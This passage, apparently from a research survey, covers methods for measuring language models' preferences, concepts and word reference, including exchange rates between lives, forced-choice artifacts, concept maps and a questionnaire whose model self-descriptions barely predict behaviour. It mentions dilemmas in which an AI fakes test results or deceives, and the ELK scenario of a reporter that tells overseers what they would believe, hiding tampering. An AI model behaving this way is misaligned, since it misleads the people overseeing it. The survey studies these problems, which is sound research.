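Of 10,000 random triples, only 22 were circular. The fitted utilities matched 92.8% of the model's majority choices. Autenrieth does not describe a held-out set, so this figure measures how well the utilities fit the data that produced them. But the fit uses only 144 means and 144 standard deviations for 10,296 pairs, so accuracy on new pairs would probably be only slightly lower.

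Most of the repeated runs added little. GPT-5.1 made the same choice in all ten runs for 74% of the pairs, so one run in each order would have given the same result for those pairs. Zhou and Ackerman ranked a similar number of outcomes (136 to 168) using typically about 9,100 answers per ranking, an eleventh of Autenrieth's total, because they chose pairs adaptively and turned random sampling off. Comparing every pair is still useful for finding particular pairs that the utilities predict badly.

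The education study also shows how the choice of outcomes affects the conclusions. Scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, the highest share of any topic, although the experts were divided about whether AI should deal with pupils' emotions at all. Autenrieth concludes that GPT-5.1 takes a side where the experts disagree. However, each topic's share includes scenarios that violate its principles. If the violations were milder for emotions than for other topics, the share would be high even if the model had no special interest in emotions. Individual scenarios are better evidence of the model's preferences. On a scale from −9.65 to 6.62, GPT-5.1's utility was 5.15 for separating facts from opinions and −6.28 for presenting a false balance.

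### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are rates at which models appear to trade some people's lives for others'. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that combined a group with a number, such as a number of lives saved in one country. For each group X, they fitted a curve to the utilities:

U_X(N) = *a*_X ln(N) + *b*_X

The slope *a* is how fast utility rises with the number of people, and the intercept *b* is the utility of saving one person. Two quantities are equivalent if their utilities are equal. When two groups have the same slope, the number of people in group X equivalent to one person in group Y is

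rate = e^((*b*_Y − *b*_X)/*a*)

By this method, GPT-4o's choices gave one Japanese life roughly the same weight as ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly the same weight as ten Christian lives. They also gave GPT-4o's own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American.

Small differences in intercept change these rates a lot, because the rates depend on them exponentially. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of ten requires an intercept difference of only 1.15, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a model with that difference would choose one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time. The rate of ten describes the same data as this 79% preference, but it also depends on the logarithmic curve.

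If the difference between the intercepts is wrong by 0.5, the exponent changes by 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the rate changes by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The true rate could then be 27 or 3.7 instead of 10.

An error in utility changes a rate more when the slope is flatter, and slopes vary a lot. Among the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman publish, DeepSeek V3.2 had a utility of −2.57 for saving one Christian and 2.49 for saving 1,000, which implies a slope of 0.73. At that slope, an error of 0.5 would double a rate. Kimi K2.5 had a utility of 1.82 for saving two humans and 2.36 for saving 60, when the alternatives were mostly animals. This implies a slope of 0.16, at which the same error would change a rate by a factor of 23.

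Mazeika and colleagues excluded any group whose utilities fitted the curve badly (a mean squared error above 0.05). This check can catch a curve of the wrong shape, but not an error in the intercept. If something about a country's name raises the utility of every outcome that mentions it, all the points move up together and the curve fits just as well. More runs wouldn't reveal the error. To estimate it, a researcher would have to describe the same people in several ways and calculate the rate for each description.

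### Forced choices when a model is indifferent

A model that must answer A or B cannot indicate that two outcomes are equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this explains the apparent ranking of nationalities. The study asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. One had four points, so the model had to lean towards one country. The other added a midpoint, "No preference".

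On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the format and that the ranking shouldn't be read as a deep bias.

One reply is that a neutral option lets the model give the answer its developers trained it to give. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing some nationalities more if asked outright, and offering "No preference" is close to asking outright. A person who claims to treat all job applicants equally may still favour some when forced to choose. On this view, the neutral option hides the model's preference, much as people hide traits in a questionnaire by giving socially desirable answers.

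Both explanations fit the result, but they predict different choices when the numbers are unequal. An indifferent model that is only breaking ties might always save one Japanese person over one American, but it should still save two Americans over one Japanese person. A model that values the lives differently should sometimes save the one Japanese person. The exchange rates come from comparisons with unequal numbers, which is evidence against mere tie-breaking. But they are based on fitted curves, whereas Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. The most useful follow-up would offer the neutral option with unequal numbers and report the raw choices.

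### Position bias as a sign of indifference

Even large models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. When they had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split for such a pair, which counts as indifference in the fit.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference between two options by picking the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Across many models, utilities also predicted held-out choices better when the researchers averaged over the two orders.

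An ordinary position bias would produce the same evidence. Suppose a model chooses the first option with probability Φ(*d* + β), where *d* is its preference for that option and β is a constant bias towards the first position. Only a large preference would overcome this bias, which is the pattern with the car. Averaging over both orders would also improve the predictions, because it cancels much of a constant bias whatever its cause.

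A strong pull toward the option listed first can hide a real preference. If *d* is 0.3 and there is no pull, the model chooses its preferred option 62% of the time. With a pull of 3, it chooses that option more than 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 0.3% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.2%, which looks like indifference. Swapping the order therefore keeps the pull from being mistaken for a preference, but it can make a weak preference hard to detect. Researchers can estimate the pull by including it in the statistical model as β, as they do for the tendency to agree in questionnaires, but a pull this strong leaves little information about *d*.

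### Changes in format and wording

Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to applicant or career coach.

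Mazeika and colleagues' own checks had given much more favourable results. They translated the outcomes into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the question after long passages of code. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The two sets of results are compatible. All of Mazeika and colleagues' variations kept the forced choice between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model had to give. The outcomes also ranged from a kayak to an asteroid impact, and a model will rank those two in the same order under almost any wording. The correlation across such a wide range can be high even when the position of a single outcome changes a lot.

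Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and two wordings correlate at 0.95. The typical difference between an outcome's two utilities is then

1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) = 0.47

This is nearly as large as the error of 0.5 that changed the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7. The coarse ordering can therefore be sound even if the order of two countries and the exchange rate between them depend on the wording.

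### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

By definition, a goal's ordering must predict choices across situations, so predicting another forced choice is weak evidence of a goal. Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the utilities matter beyond forced choices. They could predict the utilities from the model's internal activity, with better results in larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The first result shows that the model contains the information, but not that it acts on it. The second is closer to behaviour, though the model still gives up nothing by naming a painting.

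Zhou and Ackerman designed a stricter test, in which a preferred outcome depended on the quality of the model's work. They used four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, the same model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third.

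Three other models then judged which entry was better. They didn't see the promised outcome, and they compared each pair in both orders. The experiment covered seven models, four tasks and four domains, with 75 comparisons for each combination, for a total of 8,400 pairs. The panel chose a winner in 3,865.

The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome. The size of the utility difference didn't help predict the winner. Entries written for preferred outcomes were no better than entries from a standard prompt that promised funding for a children's hospital. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

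A null result means little if the judges can't detect better work or the models can't produce it. The researchers therefore ran three comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to make its best effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
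| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could clearly do better work, and the judges could detect the improvement. Even at the top of its interval, the effect of a preferred outcome is less than a seventh of the effect of urging the model to try hard. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

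The conclusion is well supported for rewards of this kind, but the experiment covered a limited range of outcomes. In three of the four domains, even the dispreferred outcome was a life saved, so the experiment mostly compared good outcomes with better ones. The harmful outcomes did reduce the quality of the work, even after the researchers removed refusals. They chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, not based on fitted utilities. The drop could therefore come from a trained reaction to harmful requests, or from a dislike that the rankings would have captured if they had included such outcomes. Fitting utilities to the harmful outcomes too, and checking whether quality falls with utility, would help separate these explanations.

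Working equally hard for every cause also doesn't show that a model has no preferences. A professional translator may care deeply about which charity receives a donation and still translate every text with the same care. A model trained to do its best on every task could be similar. Its preferences might predict what it recommends or refuses to do, but not how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that found roughly this pattern. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

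### Value rankings that predicted behaviour

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked broad values instead of outcomes, and used the rankings to predict risky behaviour. Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, has 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but reporting the fakery would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients.

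Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that supported each action and sorted them into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. If a model reports the fraud, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Each value gets an Elo rating from many such comparisons. Elo ratings were developed for chess players and work much like Bradley–Terry utilities.

The resulting rankings differed sharply from the models' stated values. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, privacy ranked 14th out of 16 for both models, but it ranked first for both in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. The dilemma rankings were also more consistent across contexts, such as healthcare and education, than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question.

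Chiu and colleagues call the dilemma rankings "revealed" preferences, but the rankings are based only on the model's answers about what it would do in imagined situations. It is unclear whether they predict anything outside the dilemmas.

The first test uses no outside data. For each value, it compares how often the actions that the value supported were risky with how often other actions were. Power seeking was only 0.22 times as common among actions supported by truthfulness, while deception was 1.69 times as common among actions supported by care. These ratios are hard to interpret because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled both the values and the risky behaviors, so they partly reflect how it uses these words. For example, it would seldom label an action both truthful and deceptive, whichever model chose the action.

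The second test is more convincing because it uses scores from a separate benchmark. HarmBench measures whether people can get a model to help with misuse such as cybercrime or biological weapons, none of which appears in the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy or truthfulness higher tended to be safer on HarmBench (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.43). Models that ranked care or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 and −0.55).

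Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But only sustainability would clearly pass a strict correction for testing 16 values. Several of the 28 models also come from the same families, which weakens the evidence further.

This result doesn't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. They changed what one model stood to gain and checked whether its work changed, while Chiu and colleagues compared different models. A ranking can predict which models are safer without causing the difference. For example, heavy training for caution may make a model both more protective of privacy in dilemmas and more likely to refuse harmful requests. To test whether the ranking itself affects safety, a researcher could train copies of one model to rank privacy higher or lower, using dilemmas unrelated to misuse, and then compare the copies on HarmBench.

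## Estimating concepts and what a model's words refer to

Fitted utilities rank outcomes that researchers have described in words. If a model ranks "the user is correctly informed" above "the user is pleased", the ranking is evidence about its preferences only if the model uses "informed" in roughly the way people do.

For a word such as "lie", a researcher can separately estimate how the model groups lies with other acts (is a white lie more like politeness or more like fraud?), where it draws the boundary of the category (is a misleading but literally true statement a lie?), and what the word refers to. A model can group acts exactly as people do and still draw the boundary elsewhere. Reference is the hardest to estimate, because some philosophers have argued that no set of answers can settle it.

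### Mapping concepts with odd-one-out judgments

A common way to measure similarity is to show three objects and ask which is least like the other two. In the example used in *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car, and a respondent who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. Researchers could instead ask a model to rate the similarity of two things from 1 to 7, but the ratings would be open to the same response biases as questionnaires. The three-object task has no rating scale, so a model can't favour one end of it. The model may still favour one position in the list, so researchers should vary the order of the objects.

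The third object gives a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

To turn the answers into a map, a program gives each object a list of weights, one for each dimension, such as how much the object is a food or a drink. The similarity of objects *i* and *j*, written *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ, is the sum of the products of their matching weights. The probability that a respondent treats *i* and *j* as the most similar pair, leaving out *k*, is

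P(*i* with *j*) = e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / (e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + e^(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ))

This formula extends Bradley–Terry to three options and replaces the utility of an outcome with the similarity of a pair. Suppose the weights for food and drink are (1.5, 0) for a tomato, (1, 1) for milk, (0.5, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for a table. If the table is the third object, the formula gives a 69% chance of pairing the tomato with the milk. If wine is the third object instead, that chance falls to 24%, and milk and wine become the most likely pair at 65%.

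The program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The choices alone don't determine the dimensions, because rotating the map changes the weights but leaves every similarity the same. The standard method, SPoSE, therefore forbids negative weights and penalises a large sum of weights, which pushes most weights to zero. The dimensions that remain are usually easy to name, partly because of these constraints.

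### A map of 1,854 objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using photographs. The 1,854 everyday objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each model judged about 4.7 million of them, matching the trials that 12,340 people had completed for an earlier study.

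That is only 0.44% of the possible triplets, and each pair of objects appears together about eight times on average. Eight answers are weak evidence of how similar two objects are, but fitting the map requires estimating only about 122,000 weights instead of 1.7 million separate similarities, so answers about a lemon and a lime also help to place the lemon relative to a car.

Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions. Du and colleagues chose to keep 66 for each model because earlier work had found 66 in people, so the matching number is not a finding.

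| | GPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini (images) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest achievable accuracy | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarity (48 objects) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The highest achievable accuracy is below 100% because a model doesn't always repeat its choice when shown the same triplet again, and different people don't always agree on a triplet. Du and colleagues report that the maps reach 87% and 86% of that maximum for the two models and 95% for people. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and counting only the improvement over guessing, the maps capture about 74% of what is predictable in each model's choices and 91% in people's.

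The researchers also fitted each map 20 times from different random starting points. For GPT-3.5, 37 of the 66 dimensions reappeared with an average correlation above 0.90. All 20 fits used the same answers, so this shows that the program finds similar solutions each time, but not that a differently worded prompt would produce the same dimensions.

Both models' maps partly resembled the human one. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. Animals, food and electronics appeared in all three maps. The human map also had dimensions for colours and shapes, such as red and tubular, while the models' maps tended to split categories more finely, for example separating wild animals from livestock.

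*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about roughly 4,400 words. In the triplet study, though, part of the gap may come from the prompts, because a general description of an object leaves out much of what a photograph shows.

### Comparing the map with brain activity

Du and colleagues then compared the maps with brain scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The maps cover single objects, so they used CLIP, a model that links images with text, to predict each scene's 66 weights. For each small region of the brain, they checked whether scenes with similar weights produced similar activity. GPT-3.5's map did about 60% as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85%. When they predicted the activity directly from the weights, GPT-3.5's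 map did 90% as well as the human map, and Gemini's did nearly as well as the human map.

This is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. Every predicted weight, for people and models, is a weighted sum of the same CLIP features, which could make the three sets of predictions similar even where the original maps differ. Gemini's map matched the regions that respond to scenes, bodies and faces better than a map built from CLIP alone, so CLIP doesn't explain the whole match. Repeating the analysis with 66 random combinations of CLIP features would show how much of the match comes from using the same features.

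### The same concepts under different questions

A map describes the answers to one kind of question, and another kind may give a different map. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from lists of features, from triplets and from direct ratings of pairs. The model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variance in the three human measures, its triplets for 69% to 82%, and its ratings of pairs for only 14% to 51%. A researcher who used only ratings would have concluded that the model's concepts were very unlike people's.

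A model's answers can also differ from what is inside the network. Du and colleagues measured how similar a model finds different objects in two ways, from its triplet choices and from its internal activity. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images. In both models, the choices were closer to people's than the internal activity was, though only slightly in Llama. A map fitted to choices is therefore good evidence about how a model will compare objects when asked, but weaker evidence about how it stores them.

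GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are both several generations old. The methods apply to current systems, but the numbers may not.

### Where a category ends

A map shows that a tomato is close to other vegetables, but not whether the model calls it a vegetable. Finding the boundary of a concept requires cases that range from clear examples to clear non-examples. If a model calls three successive shades between red and orange "orange" in 10%, 50% and 90% of its answers, the boundary is at the middle shade. An item response curve fits such data well. Its difficulty parameter marks the boundary, and its discrimination parameter shows how sharp the boundary is.

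People's categories have graded boundaries too. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked students category questions, such as whether a pumpkin is a fruit. The students disagreed about the borderline cases, and many changed their answers a month later. So a researcher shouldn't treat a model's inconsistent answers about borderline cases as errors, or force each case into a yes or a no.

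A 50% rate at the border can come from answers that vary between runs or from answers that stay the same between runs but change with the wording, so the researcher should report the two kinds of variation separately.

### Sampling a category instead of searching it

This approach works along one dimension, but most categories vary along many. Even colour has three (hue, saturation and lightness), which give over three million whole-number codes. Nearly all random codes would be poor examples of "strawberry", so most of the answers would be wasted.

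Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, borrowed a solution from cognitive science. They presented GPT-4 with two colour codes and asked which better matched a strawberry. The chosen colour became the current one, a program proposed a new colour, usually a nearby one, and the comparison began again. Suppose the model picks the proposed colour *x*′ over the current colour *x* with probability

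p(*x*′) / (p(*x*′) + p(*x*))

where p(*x*) is how strongly the model associates the colour with strawberries. Over many rounds, the sequence then visits each colour in proportion to p. The reason is that moves in the two directions balance. The sequence is at *x* a share p(*x*) of the time, so moves from *x* to *x*′ occur at a rate proportional to p(*x*)p(*x*′)/(p(*x*) + p(*x*′)), and swapping the two colours leaves this expression unchanged. Statisticians call the procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. It spends most of its questions on colours that could plausibly belong to the category.

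Zhu and colleagues compared MCMC with three other methods on the colours of six objects. In the other three, GPT-4 named a colour code outright, said yes or no to random codes, or filled in one missing number of a code at a time. They measured how far GPT-4's colours were from those people chose with sliders, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). MCMC gave the colours closest to people's for chocolate, lemon, grass and lavender. Naming a colour outright did so for strawberry, and filling in one number at a time did so for eggshell.

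The distances were large for every method, averaging 0.91 for MCMC and between 0.95 and 0.96 for the others. They may exaggerate how much GPT-4's idea of a strawberry differs from people's. The researchers divided the colours into 1,800 cells and compared chains of 500 samples with the human data, and with so few samples per cell, even two chains from the same source could look far apart. The distance between two GPT-4 chains would be a useful baseline. The format may also have contributed to the distances, because people saw the colours while GPT-4 received only numbers.

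The method can also misjudge a category's boundaries, because it assumes that the model's choices follow the formula exactly. If the model is more decisive, and chooses as though each p had been raised to the fourth power, the sequence stays nearer the best example and a bell-shaped category appears half as wide as it is. MCMC can still locate the centre of the category, but a researcher who wants its edge should check some cases near the edge with direct questions.

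### Testing a label for a unit inside the network

Researchers also look for concepts inside the network. A unit, such as a neuron, produces a number called its activation for every input. Automated methods propose a label, such as "lizard", for what makes the activation large. In the usual test, people look at the inputs with the highest activations and judge whether the label fits.

A bad label can look good when raters see only the examples that activate a unit most strongly. If a unit responds strongly to lizards and moderately to snakes and frogs, its top examples are all lizards, and raters will approve "lizard" even though it leaves out snakes and frogs. They will also approve "animal" for a unit that responds only to lizards, because every picture they see contains an animal.

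*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a unit's activation correlates with the presence of the labelled concept across a whole set of images. Checking all 50,000 images for one unit and one label would cost about $600. Most concepts are too rare for a small random sample to work. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none.

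The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and takes little compute, to estimate where the concept appears. They drew a fifth of the sample at random. For the rest, they favored images that seemed likely to affect the correlation, based on SigLIP's estimate and the activation. They then weighted each image to correct for the uneven sampling, as in the earlier example of the lawyer who checks some kinds of answer more than others.

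The raters were paid online workers who were wrong about 23% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues combine their votes by Bayes' rule. If a rater errs at rate η, each yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by (1 − η)/η, and each no divides them by the same factor, which is 3.35 for η = 0.23. If the concept has a 5% chance of being present before the votes, two yes votes and one no raise that chance to only 15%, though a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes votes raise it to 66%. With a starting chance of 50% from SigLIP, the same two yes votes and one no would give 77%.

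Choosing the images this way cut the number needed by a factor of about 13, and using Bayes' rule cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduced the cost by a factor of about 40, so a study of 1,000 unit-label pairs cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated a 150-fold saving from a smaller trial with a 13% error rate, so the saving depends heavily on the raters and units in the trial.

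Like the methods for combining judges without ground truth, this form of Bayes' rule assumes that raters err independently, but a confusing picture can mislead all three raters. Oikarinen and colleagues tried giving each picture its own error rate. The results were slightly worse, perhaps because nine ratings per picture were too few to estimate that rate.

Even the best labelling method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, so its labels accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in activation. That method also learned its labels from SigLIP, which influenced the scores through the starting chances. With the same starting chance for every picture, the method still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, was no longer statistically significant in either network. SigLIP's influence is a shared error that would shrink with more raters, whose votes gradually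 outweigh the starting chance, but not with more pictures judged by the same few raters.

The study covers networks that classify images. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a similar design for language models, with a language model as the rater. The rater is given a label and a mix of text examples, some that activate the unit at varying strengths and some that don't activate it, and has to pick out the ones that do. Both designs test what activates a unit, but measuring how the unit affects the model's output requires a different experiment.

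### Answers that fit more than one reference

An argument in W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) implies that even if a model grouped things as people do and drew every boundary where they do, this would not settle what its words refer to. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could refer to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so speakers would give the same yes or no answer to "Gavagai?" on all three readings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which phrase means "the same", and translating that phrase differently would make the answers fit a different reading of "gavagai".

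Quine later gave a more general version, which the Canberra question can illustrate. Let "Canberra" refer to Sydney and "Sydney" refer to Canberra. Then reinterpret every description so that it is true of one city exactly when it used to be true of the other. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" remains true, because "Canberra" now refers to Sydney and "is the capital of Australia" is now true of Sydney. In general, if *f* swaps the two cities, a name for object *o* becomes a name for *f*(*o*), and each description P becomes P′, where

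P′(*f*(*o*)) is true exactly when P(*o*) is true

Every sentence has the same truth value under both interpretations, so all the answers a model could give fit both. Asking more questions therefore cannot determine which interpretation is correct, just as it cannot determine the zero point of an item response scale.

Donald Davidson accepted the argument but thought it harmless. He likened different ways of assigning reference to different temperature scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. In his view, to understand a speaker we need to know when whole sentences are true, and we find out by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters. This assumption is called the principle of charity. On this view, a researcher can stop asking what "Canberra" refers to and study which sentences the model accepts in which circumstances. In an audit, however, charity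 can hide a model's mistakes. If the model often calls dangerous plans "safe", a charitable interpreter may wrongly conclude that it means something else by the word.

David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some interpretations are better than others. Some properties are more natural, meaning that they reflect real similarities between things, while others are patched together from exceptions. Lewis held that when two interpretations fit the use of a word equally well, the one that assigns the more natural property is correct. "Is the capital of Australia" is therefore a better interpretation than "is the capital of Australia, with Sydney and Canberra exchanged". Naturalness works like a statistical prior, because it favors one hypothesis over another when the answers are consistent with both. It helps less with words such as "harm", for which several reasonable definitions seem about equally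 natural.

### Whether models' words refer at all

A separate dispute is whether a language model's words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which relates text to something outside it. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains their argument, a model cannot perceive the objects that speakers intend to talk about, so it cannot learn those intentions.

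In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer the title question using externalism, a theory of reference. On this view, people today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him or having accurate beliefs about him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. Models are trained on text written by that community, so the history of the text may be enough for "Shakespeare" in a model's output to refer to Shakespeare.

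*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the worry that this requires too little for reference, since a historical link from the output back to an object could be enough. It reports a stricter account by Coelho Mollo and Millière, in which the model's internal states must carry information about the thing referred to, and a selection process such as training must have given them the function of carrying it. Names that a model invents are a harder case for a purely historical account, because no earlier speaker has connected them to anything.

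If externalism is right, a model's answers are poor evidence of what its words refer to, because that depends on where the words came from. The history of "Canberra" leads back to Canberra, which rules out the swap. It doesn't rule out Quine's alternative, that "rabbit" refers to rabbit parts, because any history that leads to a rabbit also leads to its parts. A model can also apply a word badly even when the word refers correctly, so a researcher who wants to predict how a model will use "lie" still has to measure which cases the model counts as lies.

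### Two readings that agree wherever people can check

Other ambiguities have practical consequences. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a proposed series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place. To predict that picture, this part of the system must represent the tampering in some form.

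The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer those cases perfectly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms and reports what is true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and reports that. The two give the same answers when people judge correctly and different answers when tampering fools people.

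A model that reports what is true and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, fit correct training labels equally well. If people label some cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes. Checking a sample has the same limit. A judge that matches a lawyer on all 200 checked contracts may have learned to recognise what is true or to predict what a lawyer would believe.

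Unlike Quine's interpretations, which agree on every possible question, Christiano and colleagues' two reporters disagree on some questions, but people can't label those questions by looking at the video. A researcher can sometimes get around this by creating a case where the truth is known but hidden from the person in it. The test of sycophancy is a small example. The researcher knows that Australia's capital is Canberra and writes a user who believes it is Sydney, so reporting the truth and reporting the user's belief give different answers. But a model that passes might still be reporting what well-informed people believe. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to build richer training data and argue that none fully solves the problem.

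### Finding the questions that separate two readings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses "lie" for any false statement or only for one meant to deceive, and the two definitions differ on 1% of everyday cases. A random sample of 500 questions will contain five that can separate them on average, and one sample in eight will contain two or fewer. The remaining answers would show high agreement with either definition, with a small standard error, but wouldn't help the researcher choose between them.

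Five questions might be enough if each answer were reliable, but single answers usually aren't. If the model's answer matches its actual reading 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will indicate the right reading only 68% of the time. With 100 questions that separate the readings, the majority would indicate the right one 97% of the time. Finding those 100 by random sampling would take about 10,000 questions.

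Writing the cases deliberately is far more efficient. The researcher states both readings in full, looks for situations where they give different answers, and varies everything else. Suppose "lie" could mean any false statement or only one meant to deceive. An honest mistake, such as a guide giving the wrong closing time because the museum has just changed it, is a lie only on the first reading. The researcher also asks about false statements meant to deceive, which are lies on both readings, to guard against a bias towards yes or no.

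The search can cover only definitions that someone has thought of, and a third definition may also fit all the new answers. The chosen cases also overrepresent unusual situations, so estimating how often the model misuses the word in ordinary conversations still requires a random sample.

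## Testing whether the estimate measures the property

A precise, repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so a researcher has to compare it with evidence from outside the test.

### A reliable questionnaire that barely predicts behaviour

Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests. There were 240 statements for models to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four options. About half of the statements were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the ratings found five groups of related statements, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The final questionnaire kept 100 statements.

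This test is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each of the five properties, and the first 15 runs produced nearly the same groups of statements as the last 15.

To find out how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 replies in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five properties. Three language models also rated the full set, except that none rated models from its own developer. The table shows correlations across the 25 models, and the reliability of each model's average rating from people:

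| Property | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

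People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings. The mismatch is most telling for guardedness, the property people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

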